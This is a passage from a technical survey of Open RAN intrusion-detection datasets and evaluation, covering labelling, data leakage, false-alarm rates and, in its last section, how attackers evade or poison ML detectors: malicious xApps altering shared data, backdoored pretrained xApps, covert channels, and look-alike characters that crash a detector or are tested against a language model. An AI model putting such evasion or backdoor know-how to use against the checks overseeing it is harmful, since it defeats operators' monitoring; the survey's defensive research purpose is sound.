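The *Radio Access Network Anomalous State Detection Dataset*, published in 2025 by NIST, the US standards institute, contains measurements from a network built with commercial hardware and running LTE, the generation before 5G. NIST recorded the network in two states, with encryption on and with encryption off, and the dataset contains no attacks. The measurements cover several layers of the protocol stack, and NIST also provides statistical summaries.

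Some attacks disable encryption. The NIST data can show what ordinary measurements look like when encryption is off, but they do not include the messages an attacker would send to disable it. A detector that receives MobiFlow records would not need to infer from measurements whether encryption is off, because each record includes the encryption algorithm in use.

### The datasets side by side

| Dataset | Setting | Size | Attacks | Normal data | Measurements | Basis of labels |
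|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetsLab, intrusions | Physical testbed | 42 paired runs | DoS, DDoS, scans, password guessing, web attacks | 10 of 42 runs | Flows and radio | Flow |
| Netslab, storms | Physical testbed, 3 modems | 30-minute attack scenarios | Two kinds of signalling storm | Separate scenarios | Flows and radio | Scenario |
| Xavier and colleagues | Testbed, 5 mobility patterns | 7 traffic classes | Three denial-of-service tools | 4 of 7 classes | Radio KPIs | Traffic class |
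| NIST | Commercial LTE hardware | 3 parts | None; encryption switched off | Encryption on | Several protocol layers | Network state |
| Wen and colleagues | Real phones and emulator | Over 100 normal connections | Five signalling attacks, emulated | Separate recordings | RRC and NAS messages | Message |
| *NCSRD-DS-5GDDoS* | Physical testbed, 9 devices | 620 MB | Five kinds of flood | YouTube and Skype | Radio, cell and core counters | Sample |
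| Genesys Lab | Emulator | 131,235 attack samples | Floods, mostly simulated | Replayed user traffic | KPIs | Recording |
| Liatifis and colleagues | Physical testbed | About 588,000 flows | Seven kinds of scan and flood | Browsing and video | Packets and flows | Attack timeline |

Anyone can download most of these files, but that doesn't automatically include the right to reuse them. NIST's catalogue entry lists the institute's open licence. NetsLab's pages link to Kaggle, a data-sharing site, without naming a licence, so a company would need to check the terms there before using the data to train a commercial product.

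### How the recordings get their labels

Researchers who carry out their own attacks know when each one began and ended, which makes labelling much easier than in a live network. Liatifis and colleagues used these times to label their flows by hand. This method can label harmless traffic sent during an attack as malicious, unless the labeller also checks which device sent it.

Radio measurements are harder to label because a single number may describe several phones. In Fard and colleagues' version of the NetsLab data, each window of radio data takes its label from the network flows in the same interval. A slow password-guessing attack might make up most of the flows in a window while hardly changing the radio signal. The radio data would then be labeled "attack", which is correct for the flows, even though it might contain no sign of the attack.

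The timing of the two streams is also approximate. Some DoS recordings have no timestamps for the radio data, so Fard and colleagues assumed one sample per second, after checking by hand that this was consistent with the other runs. They also discarded every window without a network flow, so the test leaves out quiet periods that a live detector would have to classify.

Wen and colleagues labelled individual messages by hand. Their windows overlap, and a window counts as malicious if it contains even one malicious message, so a single malicious message normally produces N malicious windows of length N. With ten-message windows, three separate one-message attacks would produce 30 malicious windows, but test results on those windows would still depend on only three events.

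### What the datasets leave out

Mayhoub and colleagues write in their survey of O-RAN data that no large public O-RAN datasets exist, and that operators don't share data from O1 and the RICs. Consistent with this, none of the attack datasets above was recorded from subscribers of a commercial network, although Genesys Lab's normal traffic began as recordings of real use.

*AI-Native Closed-Loop Security for 6G-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* reaches a similar conclusion from twelve datasets that recur in the research it reviews. Only one contains genuine operator records, which Telecom Italia collected in Milan and Trentino over about two months in 2013 and 2014. These records come from 3G and 4G networks and contain no labelled attacks. Researchers add artificial anomalies to them, which makes results hard to compare between studies. The survey counts three datasets recorded on 5G or Open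 RAN networks. It misses the OpenIreland, NCSRD and 6G-XSec data, but none of those contains operator traffic either.

Almost no datasets include equipment from several vendors. Netslab's storm testbed has radio units from two manufacturers, Benetel and Ettus. The Ettus unit divides work with the distributed unit differently from the way O-RAN's open fronthaul specifies. Both units belong to the same network, so the recordings do not show how the same attack looks on complete base stations from two vendors. *KPMs of O-RAN Compliant Framework in a Real Testbed Deployment* compares two open-source base-station programs, OpenAirInterface and srsRAN, but its description mentions no attacks.

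This gap matters, according to Mayhoub and colleagues, because vendors may give the same measurement different names, report it at different intervals or interpret its definition differently. A detector that learned a normal range from one vendor's error rates could therefore raise false alarms on another's, even if both networks were working equally well.

The recordings are also short. The 686,009 reports that Chatzimiltis and colleagues used would fill a little over four days if all nine devices reported every five seconds. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Jamming Detection in 5G Open RAN* (2026), one of the newest studies, uses ten recordings totaling 34.7 hours. Data covering hours or days cannot show how often a detector would raise false alarms after a software update, during a holiday or when a new application becomes popular. Mayhoub and colleagues note that events such as sudden jumps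 in delay are rare even in real network traffic, so short recordings will usually contain none.

None of the datasets in the table contains an attack on A1 or O1. DAST's recordings include delay and loss on A1, but no false policies. The survey lists both interfaces among those an attacker could exploit, but it discusses only the shortage of ordinary management data, not of attack recordings. For O1, neither kind of data is publicly available, so outside researchers cannot train even an autoencoder, which needs only normal traffic.

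Some of these gaps are easier to close than others. *Mobility Dataset from a 7.2 O-RAN deployment* (Dzaferagic and Ruffini, 2024) provides measurements from about 2,300 handovers between four base stations in a realistic commercial O-RAN setup. The description mentions no attacks, but researchers could use the data to check whether a detector mistakes ordinary movement between cells for an anomaly. They should also be able to record false A1 policies in a laboratory, since this requires no subscribers. Only an operator can provide months of traffic from a multi-vendor commercial network.

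### Why operators rarely share data

Bonati, Shirkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Twinning Commercial Network Traces on Experimental Open RAN Platforms*, give three reasons why operators limit data sharing: subscribers' privacy, legal and regulatory constraints, and the advantage the data could give competitors. The privacy concern is well founded, because signalling records can contain permanent identities and a sequence of cells reveals where a person has been. Mayhoub and colleagues add that the data may expose an operator's configuration, and that the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, limits sharing.

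Operators can anonymise data or average them over time before release, but averaging removes much of the information a detector needs. A 5-second attack covers less than 1% of a 10-minute averaging period. Removing identifiers can also make it impossible to tell whether a hundred connection requests came from one phone or a hundred.

Even if operators shared all their data, few of the records would be labelled, because live networks produce enormous quantities of them and deciding which ones belong to an attack requires scarce expertise. *AI-Native Closed-Loop Security for 6G-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes labelled attacks on real call records as essentially unobtainable outside operators' own research groups. The normal data would also be limited, because operators try only a narrow range of settings on live networks to avoid degrading the service. Their records may therefore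 not cover conditions that a different configuration would produce.

### What replayed traffic can replace

Bonati and colleagues found a way to use commercial traffic without an operator's cooperation. LTE base stations announce without encryption how much radio capacity each phone will receive. Other researchers had recorded these announcements in Madrid, with phones identified only by temporary numbers. Bonati and colleagues took the data from three suburban base stations and reproduced the traffic on Colosseum in four steps:

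1. They averaged the data over each second, then calculated the load and the number of active phones for longer windows, such as one minute.
2. They converted these figures into instructions for a traffic generator, specifying the size and rate of the packets to send to each emulated phone.
3. They ran the instructions on an emulated network and recorded the resulting traffic.
4. They compared the replayed traffic with the original, and adjusted the instructions if the two differed too much.

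For the comparison, they suggest the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. If F(x) is the share of measurements at or below the value x, the distance is the largest gap between the two curves:

D = maxₓ |F_original(x) − F_replay(x)|

A distance of 0 means the two distributions are identical. Bonati and colleagues first rescale both sets of values to run from 0 to 1, so the test compares the shape of the distributions and not the amount of traffic. The test also does not depend on the order of the values, so shuffling the minutes of a recording would leave the distance unchanged, even though it would destroy the daily rhythm and any gradual build-up that a sequence model might use.

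The public dataset is large, with more than 500 hours of measurements and 450 gigabytes of data, but it comes from an emulated network. No O-RAN dataset of that kind of scale exists from operators. It covers more than 35 kinds of measurement, recorded with up to eight phones under different schedulers and divisions of capacity. Because these settings vary, the dataset can help show how an xApp's choices affect the network, whereas a fixed recording from a live network cannot show what would have happened under another setting.

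The replay also lets researchers add attacks without harming subscribers, as Genesys Lab did with its own recordings of user traffic. For a detector that uses throughput or the share of capacity in use, the replayed traffic probably represents normal load better than a laptop streaming one video does.

The traffic is still simplified. In an example that Bonati and colleagues published, three phones each receive 560.39 messages of 1,250 bytes per second, or 5.6 megabits per second. This rate stays constant for a minute before changing to 5.1 megabits per second. Real applications send data in bursts, so a detector trained on such smooth traffic might treat ordinary bursts as anomalies. The traffic generator can also produce bursts, but the original data do not include the packets, so their exact timing and contents remain unknown.

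Bonati and colleagues acknowledge that LTE data miss some effects typical of 5G. The emulated radio channel represents a neighbourhood in Rome, not the Madrid suburb where the traffic originated. The capacity announcements also omit the RRC and NAS exchanges that a detector such as MobiWatch analyses. Although the method could handle traffic in both directions, the published dataset reproduces only traffic sent to phones, so it contains no commercial traffic from phones to compare with a flood sent by a malicious one.

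## How much of the reported accuracy survives stricter testing?

Several researchers have trained detectors on the NetsLab recordings and reported F1 scores above 0.99. In June 2026, Fard and colleagues tested seven models on the same recordings under stricter conditions, and their best F1 score was 0.72. Part of the difference arises because their models also had to name the type of attack. How each group split the data between training and testing probably matters too.

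A NetsLab run is a recording of one experiment, such as a flood or a session of normal browsing. Fard and colleagues tested every model on complete runs excluded from its training data. The groups with higher scores either mixed records from all runs before splitting them into training and test sets, or did not state that they kept the runs apart.

### How a random split leaks information

Random splitting works when records are independent, but windows from one recording are not. In Fard and colleagues' data, a 10-second window starts every 2 seconds, so each window shares 8 seconds of measurements with the next. If a random split puts 70% of the windows in the training set, the chance that neither of a test window's two immediate neighbours is in that set is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. The other 91% of test windows have a near copy in the training data, and a model can classify them correctly by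 recognising that copy.

Windows that do not overlap can also leak information, because conditions change little within a run. For example, if a laptop stood close to the antenna during a recorded flood and further away during recorded normal traffic, a model could tell the two recordings apart by signal strength alone. It would score well on other windows from those runs but miss a flood from a distant laptop.

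Fard and colleagues found that randomly splitting the NetsLab windows would leave 41 of the 42 runs with windows in more than one set. Nearly every test window would then come from a run that was also used in training.

Security researchers have known about leakage, also called data snooping, for years. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp et al., 2022) lists it among ten common pitfalls, after a review of 30 papers from leading security conferences. *An empirical assessment of ML models for 5G network intrusion detection* (Bouke and Abdullah, 2024) compares thirteen models on the 5G-NIDD dataset, with avoiding leakage a central part of the method.

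A run-disjoint split prevents this kind of leakage by keeping all windows from a run in the same set. Fard and colleagues repeated the split with ten random seeds, because with so few runs the result depends heavily on which ones are in the test set. The training sets contained 19 to 26 runs, with at least two of every traffic type, and the test sets contained 8 to 12, with at least one of every type. They fitted the scaling and encoding using only the training runs.

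The results may still be slightly too high because Fard and colleagues chose the models' settings on a single split and reused them for all ten splits. Many runs that later served as test data had therefore already influenced those settings. This probably inflates the results much less than training on near copies of the test windows does.

### Separating attacks from normal traffic

The table shows how well the seven models distinguished attacks from normal traffic in 10-second windows, averaged over the ten splits. For the detection rates, each threshold was meant to flag 1% of normal windows, and a run counted as detected if at least one of its windows scored above the threshold. The last column shows the results when Fard and colleagues averaged the scores from the two data sources. The temporal convolutional network applies learned filters along a series of windows.

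| Model | ROC-AUC, flows | ROC-AUC, radio | Runs detected, flows | Runs detected, radio | Runs detected, averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.844 | 0.961 | 84.8% | 96.1% | 84.6% |
| XGBoost | 0.837 | 0.949 | 62.4% | 93.2% | 68.9% |
| Random forest | 0.840 | 0.932 | 63.6% | 91.6% | 65.9% |
| Feed-forward neural network | 0.830 | 0.944 | 43.6% | 83.0% | 74.8% |
| GRU | 0.851 | 0.936 | 63.3% | 74.6% | 77.1% |
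| Temporal convolutional network | 0.833 | 0.945 | 71.4% | 100% | 75.5% |
| Transformer | 0.827 | 0.925 | 67.1% | 67.1% | 77.1% |

The ROC-AUC ranged from 0.925 to 0.961 with radio data and from 0.827 to 0.851 with flow records. Logistic regression, the simplest of the seven models, achieved the 0.961, a good result on unseen runs.

The advantage of radio data is fairly well supported. Fard and colleagues compared the two sources within each of the ten splits using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether they mostly point the same way. For ROC-AUC, the advantage was significant in all seven models (p < 0.014). For the detection rate, it was significant only in XGBoost, the random forest and the feed-forward network. These p-values are probably somewhat too small, because the splits reuse the same 42 runs and so are not independent.

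ROC-AUC was a poor guide to the detection rate. The Transformer's ROC-AUC was only 0.02 below the temporal convolutional network's, but the Transformer missed a third of the attack runs while the other model missed none. The detection rate depends on one threshold, which depends on the highest-scoring 1% of normal windows. The dataset has ten normal runs, and at least one went to validation and one to testing, so each threshold came from at most eight. One unusual run could raise the threshold enough to make a model miss several attacks.

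### Why adding flow records did not help

Fard and colleagues trained one model on radio-link data and another on flow records, then averaged their scores. This reduced the average detection rate in five of the seven models, by 8 to 26 percentage points. In principle, combining the two sources should give a detector more evidence, because a phone that floods a server affects both.

They attribute the losses to dilution. In a hypothetical example, a radio model gives an attack window a score of 0.70, above its threshold of 0.60, but the flow model gives the same window 0.30, so the average is 0.50. The combined detector's threshold may well be 0.55, because the flow model also gives high scores to some normal windows. The combined detector would then miss an attack that the radio model alone had caught. Averaging helped only the GRU and the Transformer, the two models with the lowest detection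 rates on radio data.

Fard and colleagues also tried combining the scores using weights learned by logistic regression. When the base model was also logistic regression, this learned combination produced the highest ROC-AUC in the study, 0.973, but the detection rate fell from 96.1% to 67.9%. Selecting by ROC-AUC alone would therefore have meant missing about eight times as many attack runs. The learned combination had a lower detection rate than radio data alone for all seven models.

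None of the differences between radio data alone and averaged scores was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few runs. The losses for XGBoost and the random forest came closest, at p = 0.063. Pooled over the ten splits, the GRU's detection rate rose from 75.3% to 77.9% with averaged scores. The published percentages are consistent with 77 tests on attack runs, so the gain would be two runs. The experiment therefore gives an operator no reason to pay for flow monitoring as well as radio measurements, but it does not prove that combining them is harmful.

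### Recognising the type of attack

The models did much worse when they had to sort traffic into six classes, made up of normal traffic and the dataset's five families of attack. Fard and colleagues calculated an F1 score for each class and averaged the six, so rare classes counted as much as common ones. Random guessing among six equally common classes would score about 0.17.

XGBoost with averaged scores did best, with an F1 of 0.683 for 10-second windows and 0.724 for 5-second windows. The 10-second result had a standard deviation of 0.116 over the ten splits, so a single split could have given a quite different F1. The share of DoS windows in the test set also varied, from 10.7% to 30.4% depending on the split.

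Averaging the two sources improved this overall score for every model. The gain was largest for web attacks, where XGBoost's F1 rose from 0.678 with radio data alone to 0.900 with both sources, because these attacks affect both web traffic and the use of radio resources. For DoS and DDoS, averaging made XGBoost worse because its flow model could hardly identify either class, so that model's scores added mostly noise.

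XGBoost's most common mistake was to classify an attack as normal, which accounted for 52.9% of its errors. It classed 37.3% of DoS windows as normal, along with 29.4% of password-guessing windows and 22.9% of DDoS windows. Fard and colleagues measured a DoS error of between 27% and 46% across all 42 combinations of model, data source and window length.

They conclude that the problem lies in summarising each window with averages and standard deviations, because simple and complex models made similar errors. A slow attack can keep a server's connections busy while sending very little data, so its 10-second averages look much like those of a lightly used phone. This is plausible, but the flow results do not fit it completely. With 5-second windows, the three models that also used earlier windows classed 27% to 28% of DoS windows as normal, compared with 37% to 46% for the other four. Some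 of the missing information therefore seems to lie in the order of the windows, although the radio data showed no such gap between the models.

The labels may also contribute, because they come from the flows and may not align exactly with the radio data. But poor alignment cannot be the main cause, because the models that used only flow records made the same mistake about as often.

### Higher scores on the same recordings

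Other researchers report far better results with NetsLab data. In *Design and Implementation of an AI-based IDS xApp for Open RAN* (December 2025), Yu, Lee and Kim described four models that classify single flow or radio records as normal or attack. They balanced the data so that half the records were attacks, shuffled the records, and used 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. Their Transformer had an F1 score of 0.996 on both flow and radio data.

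Shuffling put records from the same run in all three sets. Yu and colleagues also left each record's time and its phone and cell identifiers among the radio inputs. NetsLab recorded normal traffic and attacks in separate runs, so a model could work out which run a record came from using the time alone.

*Performance Analysis of an AI-Based IDS xApp for Cyberattack Anomaly Detection* (Yu and Kim, 2026) provides evidence that this happened in a later version of the system. Yu and Kim measured how much each input contributed to the results. For radio data, the timestamp and the bytes sent and received were among the most important inputs. A timestamp cannot help once the system is deployed, because every new record comes from after the training period. Arp and colleagues call such shortcuts spurious correlations.

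The later system was again trained on balanced single records, split 60/20/20, and Yu and Kim do not state whether they kept all records from a run in the same split. The three supervised models had F1 scores of 0.995 to 0.997 on radio data and 0.949 to 0.963 on flow records. The Transformer had the best overall F1 of the four models on flow records, but its F1 on scans was only 0.09.

Yu and Kim also report that performance hardly changed when they deployed the models on a near-real-time RIC. They used the same trained models and the same public dataset, so the test shows that the software works after deployment but not whether the detector can handle new traffic. They also give two conflicting F1 scores for the deployed LSTM on radio data. One is 0.995, a change of less than 0.001, and the other is 0.932, a fall of 0.064.

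Yu and colleagues report accuracy close to 100% for the detector in *Silent Signals, Loud Threats*, a paper by the group that recorded the data. Fard and colleagues note that this result comes from a single split that allowed data from the same run into both the training and test sets.

| Study | Data | Division of the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Silent Signals, Loud Threats* | NetsLab | One split, runs not kept apart | Accuracy close to 100% |
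| Yu and colleagues | NetsLab, single records | Shuffled, 60/20/20 | F1 up to 0.996 |
| Yu and Kim | NetsLab, single records | 60/20/20, treatment of runs not stated | F1 up to 0.997 |
| Fard and colleagues | NetsLab, 10-second windows | Runs kept apart, ten splits | ROC-AUC up to 0.961 on radio data; six-class F1 up to 0.683 |

The gap between these results reflects more than leakage. Fard and colleagues used windows instead of single records, left out phone identifiers and did not balance the classes, and their lowest scores come from a harder task. Their models also had few training examples, in some splits only two runs of a given attack. A larger dataset with the same strict split might well produce better results. Isolating the effect of leakage would require testing the same model under both kinds of split, which none of these papers reports doing.

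Testing on later records is more realistic than testing on shuffled ones, but it is only a partial remedy. In *An AI/ML Framework-Driven Approach for Malicious Traffic Detection in Open RAN*, Lee and Kim (2025) took the first 150,000 of the 3,175,140 OpenIreland records in order of time and divided them 60/20/20. Their combination of a Transformer and a convolutional network was about 98.3% accurate with five records per window. Because all the records came from the first 5% of the dataset, the same devices and attacks may appear in both the training and test sets.

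The choice of records also made the score easier to achieve. Attacks made up 60.4% of the records, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have been 60.4% accurate, with an F1 score of 0.75. The inputs included six features that help identify individual traffic flows. Accuracy was highest, at about 99%, when the model received one record at a time, so its ability to analyse sequences did not contribute to the best result.

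On balanced data, a detector can get a mediocre F1 score without learning anything useful about the difference between attacks and normal traffic. Yu and colleagues' autoencoder did so, scoring 0.667 by flagging almost every record. Half the records were attacks, so its precision was 50% and its recall almost 100%.

### When one flagged window counts as success

Scoring rules can also be too lenient. Fard and colleagues counted a run as detected if the detector flagged a single window. This rule suits an operator, who needs only one alarm to start investigating, but a long run gives the detector many chances to raise an alarm by chance.

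Suppose a detector flags 1% of windows at random, whatever they contain. The chance that it flags at least one of n independent windows is

P = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

For 100 windows, this is 63%, so a detector that had learned nothing would "detect" almost two-thirds of such runs.

Overlapping windows are not independent, which lowers the figure. When one 10-second window causes a false alarm, its neighbours probably will too. As a rough correction, the last column of the table treats every five consecutive windows as one. The run lengths of 4, 40 and 838 windows are the shortest, median and longest of the DoS runs that Fard and colleagues tested.

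| Windows in the run | Flagged by chance, if independent | Flagged by chance, counting five windows as one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 1% |
| 40 | 33% | 8% |
| 100 | 63% | 18% |
| 838 | over 99.9% | 82% |

Chance cannot explain the best results. The temporal convolutional network detected 79% of attack runs within the first 10 seconds and all of them within 60 seconds. A random detector would have caught a few per cent at most in the first 10 seconds. The feed-forward network's 43.6% on flow records is less convincing, because chance could account for a sizeable part of it in the longer runs.

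This comparison assumes that the detectors flagged only 1% of normal windows in new runs. The threshold was set on training data, and a new normal run could easily exceed that rate. Detection rates reached 100%, but each test set had only one normal run, which is too few to estimate how often the same rule would raise at least one false alarm in a recording without an attack.

Research on time-series anomaly detection often uses a similar rule called point adjustment. If a detector flags any point within an attack, the evaluator counts every point of that attack as detected, then calculates precision, recall and F1 from the adjusted results. The rationale is again that one alarm is enough to alert an operator, but the adjustment can greatly raise the scores.

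Take an invented recording of 1,000 windows, with one attack that lasts 100 windows. A random detector flags ten windows, one of them during the attack:

| | Without adjustment | With point adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Attack windows counted as detected | 1 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| False alarms | 9 | 9 |
| Precision | 10% | 91.7% |
| Recall | 1% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.018 | 0.957 |

Point adjustment changes the score without changing the detector's output. It can turn one lucky guess into 100 correct detections but leaves the false alarms as they are, so longer attacks inflate the score more. An evaluator can avoid this by counting each attack once or by requiring the alarm to cover a minimum share of the attack. The DAST evaluation used the second option, with a minimum of 70%. Reporting a random detector's score under the same rule would also show how much of a result is due to the rule.

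### What a 1% false-positive rate means in a day

Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms because a detector makes so many decisions. If a window starts every 2 seconds, a detector that watches one cell classifies 43,200 windows a day. At a false-positive rate of 1%, about 432 of them would be false alarms.

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common attacks are. Nobody has published a reliable figure for live Open RAN networks, so suppose that one window in 10,000 contains an attack. This is about four windows a day, roughly what one short burst would produce. If the detector catches 95% of attack windows, the daily totals are:

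- Correct alarms: 43,200 × 0.0001 × 0.95 ≈ 4.1
- False alarms: 43,200 × 0.9999 × 0.01 ≈ 432

Only 4.1 of 436 alarms, or 0.9%, are real. An analyst would have to investigate more than 100 alarms to find one attack window.

Neglecting this effect is called the base-rate fallacy, and Arp and colleagues list it among their pitfalls. Sommer and Paxson argued in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) that intrusion detection is unusually hard for machine learning because of the consequences of errors. A poor recommendation does an online shop little harm, but every false alarm takes up an analyst's time.

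Improving recall hardly changes the result. Even if the detector caught every attack window, 99% of its alarms would still be false. Reducing the false-positive rate helps much more:

| False-positive rate | False alarms per cell per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 432 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 43 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 4.3 | 49% |

The problem is rarely visible in test data, which contain far more attacks than a network normally would. In Fard and colleagues' test sets, only 13% to 29% of windows were normal. Yu and colleagues used equal numbers of normal and attack records, and their Transformer had a precision of 99.86% and a recall of 99.4% on radio data, which implies a false-positive rate of about 0.14%. With one attack in 10,000 records, the same error rates would give a precision of about 7%, even if leakage had not improved the results.

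The number of false alarms also depends on how often the detector makes a decision. DAST has a false-positive rate of 15.8%, but it would produce only about 68 false alarms a day because each decision covers 200 seconds. The DDoS detector that Chatzimiltis and colleagues tested has a rate of 0.05%, but it classifies each phone separately. With nine phones each reporting every five seconds, one decision per report would produce about 78 false alarms a day, and a busy cell has many more phones.

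An operator can reduce the burden by grouping alarms. A detector may flag five overlapping windows for the same harmless event, so 432 flagged windows might amount to fewer than 100 separate incidents. Requiring several flagged windows in a row would remove more false alarms, but it would delay detection and miss short attacks. An operator can also use the detector as a filter for a slower, more accurate check, which makes a low share of real alarms easier to accept. In each case, tests should measure how many incidents per day reach a person or trigger an automatic response.

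Measuring a very low false-positive rate takes a lot of normal traffic. If a detector raises no false alarms in n independent normal windows, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate is about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, researchers would need 30,000 such windows with no false alarms. With 10-second windows that do not overlap, that is about 83 hours of normal traffic. The radio data in the NetsLab dataset cover at most 12.5 hours, including the attacks.

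## Can an attacker make the detector miss the attack?

The attackers in the tests described so far did not try to deceive the detector. An attacker who can change the data a trained detector receives might carry out the same attack without raising an alarm, which researchers call evasion. In the invented flood from an earlier section, the autoencoder's error was 0.345 and the threshold was 0.020. To evade the detector, the attacker would have to alter the measurements so that the error stayed below 0.020 while the flood continued.

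A search found only two tests of whether an attacker can evade an O-RAN intrusion detector. The same team ran both, and each used five altered messages. There is more evidence on xApps that do other jobs, where small changes to stored data reduced accuracy from about 98% to almost zero. One defence restored most of the lost accuracy, but the experiment did not include an attacker who had prepared for the defence.

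### Evasion and poisoning

Mayhoub and colleagues distinguish evasion, which changes a model's inputs after training, from poisoning, which changes the training data. Evasion leaves the model intact and works only while the attacker keeps altering the inputs. The effects of poisoning last until someone retrains the model on clean data.

Poisoning can also create a backdoor, which makes a model behave normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. An operator might buy such a model without knowing it. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) says the market in pretrained xApps is growing because training the best ones costs more than individual operators can sustain. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor unless the test data contained the trigger.

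Researchers do not use the terms consistently. *KPI Poisoning*, for example, uses "poisoning" for tampering with the data that a finished model receives rather than its training data. The distinction is also less clear when a detector keeps learning, as *ARGOS* does, because altered data that escapes detection could become part of its training data.

### What an attacker needs

To evade the detector, an attacker needs a way to alter its input. In Open RAN, this usually means write access to the shared data layer (SDL), control of an E2 node, or a position on the link between the node and the RIC.

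Dayaratne, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC*, consider a malicious xApp with access to the SDL especially plausible because it costs little compared with a jammer or a fake E2 node, and because harmful apps have entered the iOS and Android stores despite security checks. They assume that the xApp can read and write everything in the SDL, citing a study by the O-RAN ALLIANCE's security group which noted that the RIC's databases lacked authentication or authorisation.

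Research on the O-RAN Software Community's RIC makes this assumption more credible. *Open RAN*, an article by the security company Trend Micro, describes an access-control weakness that an xApp could use to disrupt E2 services. In *Covert Communication Channels in the O-RAN SC Near-Real Time RIC* (2026), Balint, Thimmaraju and Schmid placed two xApps in separate security zones and blocked direct communication and shared storage between them, but the xApps could still exchange data through a RIC component that both used. The experiment shows that isolation can fail even when an operator has configured it, although it leaked data and did not alter a detector's input. Commercial RICs may be better protected, and an operator can inspect an xApp before installing it.

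Taking over an E2 node is harder for an outsider, but in a network shared by several operators, the attacker may own the node and hold valid credentials, as in *Rogue Cell*. In that simulation, false reports raised the average number of devices the cell served from 4.27 to 10.61, an increase of 148.5%. The 248.5% reported for this attack is the second number as a percentage of the first. The attack deceived a traffic-steering xApp, not an intrusion detector.

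An attacker on the link has to change the contents of messages, not just delay or drop them. The IPsec encryption specified for E2 should prevent such changes, so the attack is realistic mainly where an operator has left encryption off or configured it badly. Encryption can also be missing inside the RIC. Hung and colleagues, as cited by Dayaratne and colleagues, found that the component managing E2 connections used unencrypted HTTP.

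Attackers have more limited access through phones, which report some of the measurements the network relies on. Mayhoub and colleagues warn that a group of hijacked phones could send false measurements. *Rogue Cell* reports that *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (Habler, Bitton and colleagues, 2022) showed that manipulated signals from a phone could cause incorrect anomaly detection. Habler and colleagues treat anomaly detection as a way to manage network resources, so their result probably applies more to poor service than to intrusions.

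To hide an attack launched from outside the RIC, an attacker often also needs access to the RIC itself. For example, a jammer transmits over the air while a malicious xApp on the RIC hides the jamming. Combining the two takes more organisation than either attack alone. A malicious xApp that can send control commands could also do damage without a jammer, and might then use evasion to hide its own activity.

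The attacker's position determines which defences can work. Alimohammadi and colleagues assume that the RIC is trustworthy and that an attacker falsifies measurements before they reach it. Dayaratne and colleagues place the attacker inside the RIC. A check on incoming E2 messages would miss changes that a malicious xApp later made to data in the SDL.

### Two tests on intrusion detectors

Dayaratne's team carried out the first direct test in August 2025, in *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN*. They tested the autoencoder from MobiWatch, the xApp that looks for unusual signalling messages, on an attack that disconnects a chosen phone. The original recordings contained only three examples of the attack, so the team added 17 artificial ones, making 20 attacks among 1,016 messages.

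The researchers trained ten versions of the autoencoder on 700 normal messages, with windows of one to ten messages. On unaltered data, most versions had an F1 score above 0.75. The researchers then replaced characters in the names of five messages with others that look almost the same but have different character codes. Two of the five messages belonged to attacks and three were normal.

All ten versions crashed at the first altered message. MobiWatch assigns a column to each known message type, and the altered name matched none of them. The fault was in the data-preparation software, and the neural network never received the message. An operator who monitors the xApp would notice a crash, unlike a missed attack. Without such monitoring, the network would lose its detector without an alarm.

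The researchers acknowledge that error handling could prevent the crash but point out that the detector might then skip the altered messages. The 3GPP standards define a fixed list of message types, so the software could instead treat any unknown name as a sign of tampering and raise an alarm. This check would have caught all five altered messages, but it would not detect a false record whose values were all permitted. The researchers tested neither error handling nor input validation.

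They also tested a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without training it for the task. It processed every message without crashing, but its F1 score was only 0.087 to 0.319, depending on the window length. A detector that flagged every window could do as well. In a later version of the dataset, 191 of the 1,007 ten-message windows contain an attack, so such a detector would score 0.319.

The language model did much better in the same team's second test, reported in *From Description to Detection* (October 2025). This time it was given the previous message with the same temporary identity and a description of the attack. The autoencoder crashed again on five altered messages, while the language model classified all five correctly. Only two of the five were attacks, and a perfect result on five messages is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 48%.

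The language model's results on unaltered data also depended heavily on the set-up. The table shows F1 scores from the second study. The last column gives the score a detector would get by flagging every window.

| Messages per window | Autoencoder | Language model | Flagging every window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 1.000 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.076 |
| 10 | 0.530 | 0.225 | 0.319 |

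The autoencoder's scores are somewhat inflated because the test data included its training messages. The language model's perfect score in the first row depended on the attack description and the choice of model. Only two of 150 automatically generated descriptions gave perfect detection, and even the 37 most complete averaged an F1 score of 0.435. Four other language models of similar size also found every attack but wrongly flagged between 3% and 67% of normal messages.

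Speed also limits how much traffic the model can check. It takes 0.03 seconds per message on a data-centre graphics processor, or about 33 messages a second if it handles them one at a time. A phone can exchange nearly 20 control messages when it attaches, so a busy cell would need parallel processing or a filter to choose which messages the model checks.

Neither test shows that language models resist evasion in general, because the researchers limited the attacker to look-alike characters and excluded deleting or corrupting records. They also acknowledge that altered characters could bypass the language model.

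### Evasion of other xApps

Most measurements of evasion in O-RAN come from xApps that classify radio interference. Sapavath, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN*, built an xApp that identifies the type of interference from an image of the radio signal. The base station then chooses a countermeasure, such as a more robust transmission format or a different frequency. A malicious xApp used two established methods from machine-learning research to change the images in the shared database.

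The stronger method cut the classifier's accuracy from 99.9% to zero on synthetic 5G signals. On a public collection of recorded signals, accuracy also fell steeply from 98.5%. The weaker method, at high strength, made the classifier no more accurate than random guessing. In a simulated network, misclassifications led to the wrong countermeasures, which reduced capacity and increased transmission errors. Sapavath and colleagues did not test any defences.

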